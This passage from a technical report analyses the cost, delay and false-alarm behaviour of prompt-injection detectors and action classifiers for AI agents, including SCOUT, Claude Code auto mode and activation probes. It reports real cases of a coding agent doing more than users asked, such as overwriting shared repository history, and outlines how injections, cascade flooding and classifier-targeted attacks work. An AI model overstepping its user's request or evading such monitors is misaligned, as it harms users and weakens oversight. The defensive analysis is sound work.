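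To raise a false alarm in no more than 1 percent of 40-scan tasks, a detector could flag only about one harmless result in 4,000. That limit applies to the whole result, even if an encoder scans it in pieces. If the encoder scans each 3,000-token result in six pieces and flags 1 percent of harmless pieces, 91 percent of tasks will have a false alarm in at least one of their 240 pieces.

Few published tests are large enough to confirm such low rates. *AgentRedBench* (2026) presents an encoder classifier for tool results that flagged none of 110 realistic, harmless results. The 95 percent confidence interval for its false alarm rate extends to 2.7 percent, and at that rate two thirds of 40-scan tasks would have at least one false alarm. When a test produces no false alarms, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of texts, so it takes about 3,000 harmless texts to show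 that a detector stays below 0.1 percent.

Real errors are not independent. A detector that wrongly flags one bank statement will probably flag the next, and an agent that handles payments may call the same tool 20 times. *StepGuard* traces 43.6 percent of its false positives to harmless uses of sensitive tools. For a given average rate, clustering disturbs fewer tasks, but those tasks have many alarms, and retrying them doesn't help. With an average false positive rate of 1 percent per scan and 40 scans per task, the share of tasks disturbed could be anywhere from 1 percent, if the alarms fall in as few tasks as possible, to 40 percent, if no task has more than one.

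Liu's AgentDojo results allow a rough check of the formula. With about 3.5 outputs per task and 30 percent of them flagged, the formula predicts that Protect AI's model and PIGuard would each block about 71 percent of tasks. Liu found that Protect AI's model blocked 69 percent and PIGuard 60 percent. The formula is therefore fairly accurate for short tasks, though it somewhat overestimates how many are blocked. The error could be larger for long tasks that use the same tools repeatedly.

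By the same arithmetic, one in three 40-scan tasks includes at least one scan slower than the p99. This matters less than in chat, because an agent's user waits for the whole task. If a detector had the delays in AMD's log, 40 scans would take about 8 seconds, and a single scan at the p99 would add half a second. For agents, the mean is usually more useful for planning than the p99, unless the slowest scans miss a deadline and stop the task. Slow scans also cluster, so a task that runs during a busy period may have many of them.

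The chance that an attack gets through during a task depends on what the application does after an alarm. Suppose an attacker plants five different injections in pages that the agent will visit, and the detector has a 90 percent chance of catching each one. If the application removes flagged text and continues, the attacker has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one injection past the detector. If the application ends the task at the first alarm, the chance falls to 10 percent, but every false alarm also ends the user's task.

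### Overhead measured on agent benchmarks

AgentDojo is the most common benchmark for these measurements. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of defences on it, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The times and attack success rates in the table come from runs with injections, and the task completion figures come from runs without them.

| Defence | How it works | Seconds per task | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeed |
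|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.5 | 58% | 33% |
| PIGuard | Encoder | 6.7 | 35% | 2% |
| PI Detector | Encoder | 8.6 | 33% | 10% |
| Prompt Guard | Encoder | 10.1 | 40% | 17% |
| PromptArmor | LLM removes injected instructions | 21.1 | 54% | 1% |
| DataSentinel | LLM-based detector | 25.8 | 51% | 28% |
| AttriGuard | Reruns the agent's step | 32.4 | 67% | 0% |

The encoders appear to make the agent faster. He et al. explain that the filters shorten the context, so the agent has less to process. With PIGuard, the agent used a third as many input tokens as without a defence. Part of the apparent speedup is a real benefit, because an agent that never receives an injection doesn't spend time obeying it. But the agent also completed 40 percent fewer harmless tasks with PIGuard, and tasks that fail early take less time. Benchmark times are therefore hard to interpret without completion rates.

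PromptArmor nearly doubled the time per task but kept almost all of the agent's usefulness. AttriGuard takes longer because it reruns each step with the outside text rewritten to sound less like a command, and blocks any tool call that the agent no longer makes in the rerun. The slower defenses resisted persistent attackers better. In tests by He and colleagues that allowed up to 200 attempts per case on a smaller set, attacks succeeded in 52 percent of cases against PIGuard, 30 percent against PromptArmor and 7 percent against AttriGuard. The harmless runs covered only about 92 tasks, so AttriGuard's lead over the undefended agent in those runs may be due to chance.

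Most AgentDojo tasks are short, so the benchmark understates how much screening overhead grows with the number of tool calls. Some of its travel tasks take up to 18 calls. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, AttriGuard cut completed travel tasks by about 20 percent, because the agent's behaviour on long tasks varied between runs and AttriGuard misclassified the variation as an attack.

Completion rates from runs with attacks need more caution. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that PI Detector cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed under attack from 61 to 32 percent. But in some AgentDojo tasks, the injection replaces information that the agent needs, such as the details of a bill, so the agent couldn't complete the task even with a perfect detector.

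On harmless AgentDojo tasks, *AgentSentry* (2026), which tests whether outside text is driving the agent's actions, increased the average time from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds and the tokens from 4,654 to 11,698. Over the complete benchmark, *TraceGrant* (2026), which authorises each action against the user's task, increased the average time per task from 22.9 to 30.2 seconds. It added one model call per task (17 percent) but used 37 percent more tokens, because its security records stay in the context and the agent's model processes them again at every step.

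Such ratios depend heavily on the agent. MELON, another defence that reruns the agent's steps, multiplied the time by 1.4 with Gemini and 2.1 with Llama in He and colleagues' tests. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* reports a factor of 2.8 with GPT-4o.

The latter comparison also gives the most extreme token figure, an average of 501,294 per task for Task Shield against 8,020 without a defence. This is probably an error, because it would mean that banking tasks used 766,072 tokens in 4.2 seconds. The figures are also much higher in the later groups of tasks, as would happen if a counter were never reset. Task Shield's completion rate is more informative. It raised many false alarms, but the agent still completed 84 percent of tasks, compared with 80 percent without it, because Task Shield responds to an alarm by telling the agent to correct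 its action instead of blocking it.

On longer tasks, the number of LLM screening calls affects the total delay more than the speed of each call. *AgentBouncer* (2026) tests defences on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Its own system uses fixed rules to decide most requests that the agent's tools make to the operating system, and an LLM to decide the rest. It made 7.8 LLM decisions per task, and the average time rose from 60 to 108 seconds. AgentSentinel, an earlier system, made 63.7 LLM calls per task and increased the time by 356 percent, to about 274 seconds. Each AgentSentinel call added less time, roughly 3.4 seconds against 6.2 for AgentBouncer, but there were about eight times as many.

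AgentBouncer also increased the cost per task by 38 percent, but this was only $0.0036 because the agent itself cost about a cent. The same judge would add a far smaller percentage to an agent that costs $2 per task.

### Subagents

A subagent is an agent that the main agent starts to handle part of a task. Zhang and colleagues describe a common design in which the main agent calls the subagent as a tool. The subagent runs its own loop with its own model and returns its report as a tool result. Subagents are already routine in coding. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, 5.7 percent of about 2 million tool calls started or managed subagents and tasks. *Codified Context* (2026) reports 1,197 calls to subagents in 283 sessions on one large software project, or about four per session.

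Each subagent's tool results need scanning, and so does its report, which may repeat an injection in the subagent's own words. If the main agent splits the 40-call task among four subagents that make 10 calls each, the four reports raise the total from 40 scans to 44. The total can rise much further if several subagents fetch the same pages, although a verdict cache would avoid the repeat scans.

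The split reduces rereading because each judge call covers only one subagent's history. The four histories total 660,000 tokens, about a quarter of the earlier 2.46 million. If the subagents run at the same time, a 1.5-second judge adds about 15 seconds for their tool results and 1.5 for the reports, instead of 60, but the detector then has to handle four scans at once. The chance of a false alarm doesn't fall. If an attack is spread across two subagents' pages, no judge receives both parts unless both survive into the reports.

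### Scanning less, more cheaply or without waiting

Scanning fewer texts reduces delay, cost and false alarms. If only 10 of a task's 40 tool results contain outside text, scanning just those with a 1.5-second judge adds 15 seconds instead of 60. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm falls from 33 to 10 percent. Operators can also skip checks on low-risk actions, as Claude Code does. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests tool-using assistants against hostile users, includes a judge that checks only tool calls that change something. The judge's two versions averaged 0.91 and 0.69 extra model calls per conversation.

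Deciding what to skip is difficult. In Richards and colleagues' data, file operations and shell commands made up 77 percent of tool calls, and both can return text that an outsider wrote, such as the instructions that come with a downloaded library. Setup and progress tools, which are easier to exempt, made up 14 percent. Messages in the user's name are sometimes better candidates for exemption. In sessions with OpenClaw, an open-source general-purpose agent, *TraceDance* (2026) found that users wrote only 31 percent of these messages and the agent's own software generated the rest, including reminders and scheduled prompts. An application can exempt generated messages with fixed wording, as long as no outside text gets into them.

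A faster, cheaper detector doesn't reduce the number of scans, so its false positive rate has to be at least as low as the judge's. *AgentRedBench*'s encoder takes a median of 39 milliseconds per tool result on one CPU core, or about 1.6 seconds for 40 results. The paper argues that users won't notice the delay because the scan happens between the tool and the model. The agent still has to wait, but 1.6 seconds is hard to notice in a task that takes minutes.

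Scanning in parallel with generation removes most of the delay, because a 1.5-second scan fits easily within the median 4.9 seconds that the models in Zhu and colleagues' data took to generate a step. The operator still pays for all 40 scans, and a third of tasks still have a false alarm.

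## Checking cheaply first and calling a judge only when needed

A cascade is a chain of detectors in which a cheap one decides most cases and passes the rest to a more expensive one. The share it passes on is the escalation rate. Most text that an application reads is harmless and looks harmless, so a cascade can avoid most judge calls. However, the judge can't correct the cheap detector's mistakes on text that never reaches it.

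### What a cascade costs

For two stages that run in sequence:

average cost = cost of first stage + escalation rate × cost of second stage

The same formula gives the average time. If an encoder classifier takes 20 milliseconds, a judge takes 1.5 seconds and the encoder escalates 10 percent of texts, a scan averages 170 milliseconds. At the hosted prices given earlier for 2,000-token texts, a million scans cost about $152, of which $60 is for Prompt Guard 2 and $92 is for GPT-5.6 Luna to judge the escalated texts and write a rationale. Using Luna on every text would cost $924.

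A cascade costs less than the judge alone as long as:

escalation rate < 1 − cost of first stage ÷ cost of second stage

With this encoder and judge, the cascade is faster on average than sending every text to the judge, unless the encoder passes on more than 98.7 percent of texts. If the first stage is a guard model that takes 0.5 seconds, the limit falls to 67 percent.

As with a verdict cache, the slowest requests improve much less than the average. One text in ten still goes to the judge, so the cascade's p99 is roughly the judge's p90 plus the encoder's 20 milliseconds. A chat application with a strict p99 limit therefore gains little until the escalation rate drops below 1 percent. An agent gains far more because its 40 scans take about 7 seconds in total instead of 60.

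An attacker can also push the escalation rate from 10 percent towards 100 by flooding the service with suspicious-looking messages. The judge then has to handle up to ten times its planned load.

### Which mistakes the judge can correct

In the simplest cascade, the encoder passes everything it flags to the judge and lets the rest through. The judge then only removes false alarms, and recall is:

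recall = encoder's recall × judge's recall on the attacks it receives

The combined recall of the encoder and judge can't exceed the encoder's, however good the judge is. Operators therefore set the encoder's threshold low and accept many false alarms from it.

Alternatively, the encoder can block the texts with the highest scores, pass those with the lowest, and send only the uncertain ones in between to the judge. The judge then can't correct the encoder's confident mistakes, which include both attacks it passed and harmless texts it blocked.

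Suppose an agent fleet reads 100,000 benign texts and 100 attacks, and the encoder scores them as follows:

| Encoder's score | Attacks | Benign texts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 60 | 500 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 30 | 9,500 |
| Below 0.1 | 10 | 90,000 |

If the judge catches 90 percent of the attacks it receives and flags 3 percent of the benign texts, the options compare like this:

| Arrangement | Texts judged | Attacks caught | False alarms | Average time | Total cost |
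|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone, threshold 0.9 | 0 | 60 | 500 | 20 ms | $6 |
| Judge alone | 100,100 | 90 | 3,000 | 1,500 ms | $92 |
| Judge checks all scores above 0.1 | 10,090 | 81 | 300 | 171 ms | $15 |
| Judge checks scores from 0.1 to 0.9 | 9,530 | 87 | 785 | 163 ms | $15 |

Both cascades miss the ten attacks that score below 0.1, and a perfect judge wouldn't change that. They differ in how they treat the 560 highest-scoring texts. Sending those to the judge as well removes 485 false alarms but lets through six attacks the encoder had caught.

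The false alarm counts are probably too low. The judge can misclassify the same texts as the encoder, such as a security article that quotes an attack, so it is likely to make more errors on escalated texts than on ordinary ones. If it flagged 10 percent of the escalated benign texts, the cascade that escalates every text scoring above 0.1 would raise 1,000 false alarms instead of 300. An operator should measure the judge's accuracy on texts that the encoder has escalated.

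### SCOUT: choosing detectors for each text

In *Send a SCOUT First*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present a system that chooses its detectors separately for each text, whereas an ordinary cascade uses the same cheap detector for all of them. They found that small detectors have different strengths. In their main test, a DeBERTa encoder caught every attack that tried to misuse the agent's tools, while GPT-4o missed 21 percent. But the encoder missed 36 percent of the attacks hidden in complex documents, compared with 14 percent for GPT-4o.

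SCOUT has seven light detectors and uses GPT-4o as its judge. The light detectors are a keyword scanner, three simple classifiers of text vectors, the DeBERTa encoder, and two detectors that read the internal activations of a larger language model. Before deployment, the operator runs every detector on 400 labelled sample texts and records each verdict, whether it was right and how long it took. To add a detector later, the operator only has to run it on the same samples.

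SCOUT handles each new text in five steps:

1. It finds the ten sample texts that most resemble the new one in structure, such as the type of document and the way an instruction might be hidden. It ignores the topic.
2. A language model with 4 billion parameters, the predictor, receives the records for the five closest samples. It estimates whether each detector will be right about the new text and how long each will take.
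3. SCOUT runs the light detectors that it expects to be right, all in parallel. If it expects none to be right, the text goes straight to the judge.
4. The detectors vote. The weight of each vote is 60 percent the detector's accuracy on the ten similar samples and 40 percent its accuracy on all 400.
5. If the vote is clear enough, the majority verdict stands. If not, the judge decides, unless the predictor expects the judge to be wrong. In that case the majority verdict stands after all.

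The measure of a clear vote is:

agreement = weight of the larger side ÷ total weight

Suppose three detectors have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and only the last one votes "benign". Agreement is 1.7 ÷ 2.2, or 0.77. SCOUT blocks the text without calling the judge if the threshold is 0.75, but calls it if the threshold is 0.875.

In one of the paper's examples, the new text is a harmless configuration file written in hexadecimal. The predictor indicated that DeBERTa would misclassify it as an attack, as it had a similar sample, so SCOUT left DeBERTa out of the vote.

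### Setting the threshold from a time budget

Raising the threshold sends more texts to the judge. Because the predictor also estimates each detector's delay, SCOUT can estimate how long a set of texts would take at any threshold, and the operator can choose:

threshold = highest value at which predicted total time ≤ time budget

Setting the escalation threshold requires a sample of real traffic, because the number of escalations depends on how the light detectors vote. The operator needs to label the sample only to set a target for missed attacks. In production, the operator can watch the escalation rate, and a lasting change suggests that the traffic has changed and the threshold needs resetting.

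The time estimates were off by an average of 2.5 percent on the main test but up to 29 percent too low on other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues argue that the method still works there because predicted and actual times rise together as the threshold goes up. But an operator with a fixed budget also needs the estimate itself to be accurate, since a job planned for 400 seconds takes 563 if the estimate is 29 percent too low. The budget also limits only the total time, not the time for any single request.

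### What SCOUT gains over the judge alone

The main test has 255 attacks and 195 benign texts, all synthetic. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many attacks hidden in long web pages, emails and tool outputs.

| Set-up | Total time | Average per text | Attacks missed | Benign texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on every text | 656 s | 1.46 s | 11.8% | 97.9% |
| SCOUT, threshold 0.55 | 87 s | 0.19 s | 10.6% | 79.5% |
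| SCOUT, threshold 0.75 | 222 s | 0.49 s | 7.5% | 87.2% |
| SCOUT, threshold 0.875 | 395 s | 0.88 s | 6.3% | 92.8% |

At the highest of these thresholds, SCOUT missed fewer attacks than GPT-4o (16 against 30) but flagged more benign texts (14 against 4). SCOUT classified 420 of the 450 texts correctly and GPT-4o 416, so they were about equally accurate, and SCOUT took 40 percent less time. The comparison slightly favours SCOUT, because the team chose 0.875 after comparing results on these same texts.

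The faster settings flag too many benign texts for most uses. With the 87-second setting, SCOUT missed slightly fewer attacks than GPT-4o in 13 percent of the time, but it flagged a fifth of the benign texts. Even the 395-second setting would be hard to use with an agent. Its false positive rate of 7.2 percent would cause at least one false alarm in 95 percent of tasks with 40 scans, compared with 57 percent for GPT-4o alone. Ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms, since many of the benign texts in this test contain instructions that could be mistaken for attacks.

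In 13 of SCOUT's 14 false alarms, the light detectors confidently agreed that a benign text was an attack, so the judge never received it. The judge did receive 14 of the 16 attacks that SCOUT missed. The light detectors therefore helped mainly by catching attacks that the judge would have missed, but they also raised false alarms that it would have avoided.

A simpler cascade achieves much of the time saving. Without the predictor, and with all seven light detectors voting on every text, the cascade took 463 seconds, missed 23 attacks and flagged 13 benign texts. Including the predictor saved another 68 seconds and caught seven more attacks, but added one false alarm. The judge matters more than the predictor. Without a judge, a majority vote of the light detectors took 26 seconds but missed a quarter of the attacks and flagged 28 percent of the benign texts.

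The predictor was trained on the same types of text as the test, so the results may not carry over to other traffic. As a check, the team fine-tuned the same small language model to detect attacks directly. It classified 97.3 percent of the main test correctly, more than SCOUT did, but caught only 25 to 47 percent of attacks on three other benchmarks.

SCOUT itself performed better on those benchmarks. IPI, like BIPIA, contains injections in outside documents, and IHEval tests how models handle conflicting instructions from different sources. The table compares SCOUT, using two additional light detectors, with GPT-4o on 1,000 texts from each benchmark.

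| Benchmark | Time: GPT-4o | Time: SCOUT | Missed: GPT-4o | Missed: SCOUT | Benign passed: GPT-4o | Benign passed: SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 1,654 s | 309 s | 4.4% | 2.6% | 83.2% | 96.8% |
| IPI | 1,504 s | 915 s | 14.4% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| IHEval | 1,476 s | 524 s | 0.8% | 13.8% | 62.6% | 82.6% |

Much of the large improvement on BIPIA comes from the light detectors, several of which were trained on other BIPIA examples. The DeBERTa encoder alone was more accurate on BIPIA than GPT-4o and took 20 seconds. The reported BIPIA time also looks too low. The paper gives an escalation rate of 36 percent, and 360 judge calls at GPT-4o's average speed would take 595 seconds. The IHEval time looks too low as well, since its 450 judge calls should take 664 seconds.

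On IHEval, SCOUT missed far more attacks than the judge did. Most of the light detectors performed close to chance on that benchmark, and SCOUT is limited by its detectors. The evaluation also didn't include attackers who target SCOUT itself, for example by making an attack resemble samples that a weak detector happened to get right.

### The predictor's own cost

According to the paper's appendix, the predictor takes 25 milliseconds per text on an Nvidia A100, or 11 of the 395 seconds. But this is an average for texts processed in batches, so it understates the latency of a single text.

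For each detector, the predictor generates about 110 tokens of reasoning and estimates. On the GPU from the earlier example, a model of this size needs at least 4 milliseconds per token. Even if the answers for all eight detectors were generated in parallel, the predictor would add about 0.44 seconds per text. The average time per text would then rise from 0.88 to about 1.3 seconds, only 11 percent less than GPT-4o alone. More of the saving would remain at the 87-second setting, where the average would be about 0.6 seconds.

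Individual users may not notice any speedup, because SCOUT would take longer than the judge alone on the 57 percent of texts it escalates at the 0.875 threshold. Those texts go through the predictor, the light detectors and then the judge. This takes 1.54 seconds by the paper's figures and nearly 2 seconds with the longer predictor time, compared with 1.46 seconds for the judge alone.

The financial case is stronger because SCOUT avoids 43 percent of judge calls, which would save about $400 per million long texts with Luna as the judge. If the predictor and light detectors occupy a $2-an-hour GPU for a total of 0.2 seconds per text, they would cost about $111 per million texts. The operator also needs enough GPU memory to hold several models at once, including one with 8 billion parameters, so the design makes sense only for a service with steady traffic.

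### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a cascade that checks a coding agent's actions. Claude Code originally asked the user before running most commands or changing files, and users approved 93 percent of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead.

The cascade judges actions, not incoming text. A separate probe scans tool results for prompt injection and, if it finds a likely attack, adds a warning to the agent's context before the agent processes the result. The cascade's error rates below therefore measure how well Claude Code stops harmful actions, not how well it detects injections. These actions may result from an injection or from an agent doing more than the user asked.

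Each proposed action passes through up to four checks:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule set by the user, such as permission to run one particular test command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a language model that answers with a single token: block or allow. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
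4. If the answer is "block", the same model considers the action again and reasons in writing before it decides.

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad user rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the riskiest actions skip the classifier. An agent can write a harmful script into the project without a check, but when it tries to run the script, the classifier checks what the script does. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, edits to certain protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, also need approval.

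The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions on a poisoned page can't reach it directly. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send the user's passwords to a web address, the classifier can block the request without seeing the file, because the user didn't ask for it. The drawback is that the classifier can't tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number found in a search from one the agent made up.

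### What the reasoning stage changes

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
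| With reasoning on flagged actions | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In this cascade, the reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the one-token check flags, so it can lower recall but not raise it. The one-token check stopped about 93 percent of the overeager actions. The reasoning stage then approved about one in nine of the overeager actions that had been stopped, but it also cleared 95 percent of the false alarms. If errors were independent, the one-token check alone would wrongly block at least one action in 97 percent of tasks with 40 checked actions, compared with 15 percent for the full cascade.

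The 17 percent figure is uncertain because it rests on only nine missed actions, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of a shared repository.

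A false alarm rarely ends the task. The agent receives notice that the classifier blocked the action and usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. It also fails closed, denying the action if the classifier returns no usable verdict.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test that compared auto mode with human approval. A research vendor replaced one approval request with a dangerous command in coding sessions by 1,053 paid testers. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same ones. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. In a separate exercise, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research created attacks designed to get past the classifier. The share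 it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public.

A third outside test covered prompt injection directly. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. It is hard to tell from this result how much the safeguards added, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models without them succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

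### Delay and billing in auto mode

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it warned that the feature might slightly increase token use, cost and delay (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). The delay comes mainly from shell commands and network requests, which need an extra round trip to the classifier before they run.

The small hosted judge from the earlier example gives a rough idea of the saving. It takes 0.4 seconds to answer with one word and 1.4 seconds to write a rationale. With 8.5 percent of checks escalated:

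average time = 0.4 + 0.085 × 1.4 = 0.52 seconds

If 15 of a task's 40 actions reach the classifier, checking them adds about 8 seconds. Having the judge write a rationale for all 40 would add 56 seconds. The real classifier is a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and may take longer. The reasoning stage adds little to the input cost because prefix caching covers everything in its prompt except the final instruction.

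Anthropic also reduces the number of checks by reusing some verdicts. Once the classifier has allowed a sandboxed command to connect to a server, it doesn't check later connections to that server until new content enters the conversation.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier's tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. A week later, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team, except for users who had already chosen another mode. Enterprise and API customers still had to turn auto mode on and pay for the classifier.

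That charge mostly ended in September. Anthropic (2026) reports in the Claude Code changelog that, from 19 September, auto mode for these customers defaults to a classifier on the provider's servers at no extra charge. The permission modes documentation lists classifier calls as billable for the same customers, probably because Anthropic had not yet updated it. Customers can still incur charges if Claude Code falls back to its built-in classifier, but it warns them when it does.

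Since 6 November, customers who have turned off telemetry or feature flags no longer get that fallback automatically. If the server can't check an action, Claude Code asks the user or denies the action. Customers on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft Foundry keep the earlier behaviour.

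## Reading the main model's own activations instead of running a second model

Encoder classifiers, guard models and judges all process text that the main model will usually process anyway. A probe avoids this duplication. It is a very small classifier that computes a score from the activations the main model produces while processing the text.

### How a probe works

The vectors that a language model's layers compute for each token, typically several thousand numbers long, are its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

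score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the function 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. Training fits w and b to labelled examples and leaves the main model unchanged.

The simplest probes use one layer's vector at the last token before the model's reply, which by then carries information from the whole conversation. Other probes use every layer at every token, which costs more:

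operations per token = 2 × layers used × vector length

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates the computation needed to screen text for a model with 46 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. A probe that reads all the layers takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. A probe that reads one layer at one token takes about 8,000 operations for the entire text.

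### When the text has to be judged first

A probe's score is ready when the main model has processed the prompt, before it writes its first token. If the application stops there, a poisoned page can't do any harm, because the model hasn't written a tool call yet. This also avoids a problem with parallel scanning, where a fast tool call can run before a slow judge finishes. The only time lost on a flagged page is the time the model spent processing it, which is 240 milliseconds for a 3,000-token page in the earlier GPU example with an 8-billion-parameter model.

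A company may want to screen documents before storing them in a knowledge base, or to keep all unscreened text out of an agent's context. In either case, screening must happen before the main model reads the text, so the probe needs its own pass through a large model. The main model can't reuse that pass later because the page will follow different text in the real conversation. The scan therefore adds the full 240 milliseconds, while an encoder classifier can scan the same page in about 20 milliseconds.

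### Measured delays

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares three probes attached to Llama-3.2-3B, a small chat model, with running a separate guard model first. All three probes use every layer and every token. The pooling probe takes the average or maximum of the activation vectors, the scoring probe learns how much weight to give each one, and the attention probe adds small attention layers with 35 million parameters in total.

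| Set-up | Delay (ms) | Prompts per second | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 26.4 | 37.8 | 6.5 |
| With pooling probe | 29.7 | 33.7 | 6.5 |
| With scoring probe | 30.9 | 32.4 | 6.7 |
| With attention probe | 40.3 | 24.8 | 7.0 |
| After ToxicChat-T5 (0.8B) | 88.3 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| After WildGuard (7B) | 100.3 | 10.0 | 21.1 |
| After Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 123.2 | 8.1 | 22.8 |

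The scoring probe added 4.5 milliseconds per prompt and Llama Guard 3 added 97. At $2 per GPU-hour, the probe costs about $2.50 per million prompts and the guard about $54. Running the guard in parallel could hide its delay, but the operator would still need memory for a second model.

The attention probe has about 1 percent as many parameters as the chat model but made each call 52 percent longer. The cause is probably the fixed overhead of launching many small GPU operations, which also limits the speed of small encoders. The chat model wrote only one token per prompt in this test, so the overhead would be a smaller share of a call in normal use, when replies are longer. The test also used inputs of at most 512 tokens, one at a time, so it doesn't show how the probes perform on long web pages or a busy server.

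The probes that needed less compute were less accurate. On ToxicChat, F1 was 0.74 for pooling, 0.80 for scoring and 0.85 for attention, compared with 0.82 for ToxicChat-T5. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the probes on a different dataset and tested them on ToxicChat, pooling fell to 0.53 and attention to 0.73, compared with 0.71 for WildGuard.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports a similar latency gap. Three separate classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt. A probe took 26 milliseconds when it needed its own pass through the model and 4 milliseconds when it shared a pass the model was already making.

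The 26-millisecond figure is a poor estimate of latency in larger systems, because the main tests used models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. A separate pass through a typical production model would take much longer. The probe also ran on a laptop GPU, while the classifiers ran on a faster desktop GPU. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the probe caught 80 percent of harmful prompts on average, compared with 93 percent for Llama Guard 3, over 99 percent for WildGuard and 30 percent for ShieldGemma.

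### Anthropic's cheaper Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to stop users from tricking Claude into helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation added 23.7 percent to the computation of the model it protected. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs, using the first generation's cost as the baseline:

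| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The figures are percentages of the first generation's overhead, not of the main model's computation. If that overhead was 23.7 percent, the last system adds about 0.8 percent to the main model's computation. This estimate is rough because the systems protected different versions of Claude.

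The last system costs about 40 times less than the single classifier, but the probe accounts for only a factor of eight. The rest comes from the cascade, newer models and more efficient software. In the cascade without a probe, the small classifier escalated about 10 percent of traffic and accounted for about 77 percent of the cost, which left about 6.4 on the table's scale for the larger classifier. The probe escalates 5.5 percent, which should reduce the larger classifier's cost to 3.5. That equals the published total for the whole system, so almost all of the remaining cost comes from the larger classifier.

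For escalated traffic, the final decision combines both scores, with a weight of 55 percent for the probe and 45 percent for the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's predictions differed more from an external classifier's than two external classifiers' predictions differed from each other, so combining the probe with a classifier corrected more errors. The jailbreak rate for the last system is uncertain because it is based on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts.

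All these probes learned to recognise harmful or toxic requests. An injection can ask for something harmless in itself, such as an ordinary payment, so the results are much better evidence on cost than on catching injections.

### Probes trained on injections

*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents InstructDetector, which checks outside text for hidden instructions before the main model receives it. InstructDetector runs the text alone through Llama-3.1-8B and takes the last token's vector from layer 14 of 32. It then pairs the text with the reply "Sure" and runs a backward pass, a calculation normally used in training, to find how each parameter affects the chance of that reply. A small neural network uses both sets of numbers to decide whether the text contains hidden instructions.

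After training on 200 texts, InstructDetector was 99.6 percent accurate on the kinds of text it was trained on and 96.9 percent accurate on news articles with injections from BIPIA. Using it to filter the text in the BIPIA benchmark reduced the attack success rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo from 34 to 0.12 percent.

InstructDetector takes far more compute than an ordinary probe because it runs two passes on top of the main model's normal work. Wen and colleagues suggest using it offline or in batches. The backward pass also adds little accuracy, since accuracy on the news articles was still 96.2 percent without it.

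Its 3.1 percent error rate would be a problem for agents. If that rate applies equally to attacks and benign texts, 72 percent of tasks with 40 scans would have at least one false alarm. The false alarm rate could be higher in practice because the test's benign texts were encyclopedia and news articles, while an agent's emails and files often contain harmless instructions.

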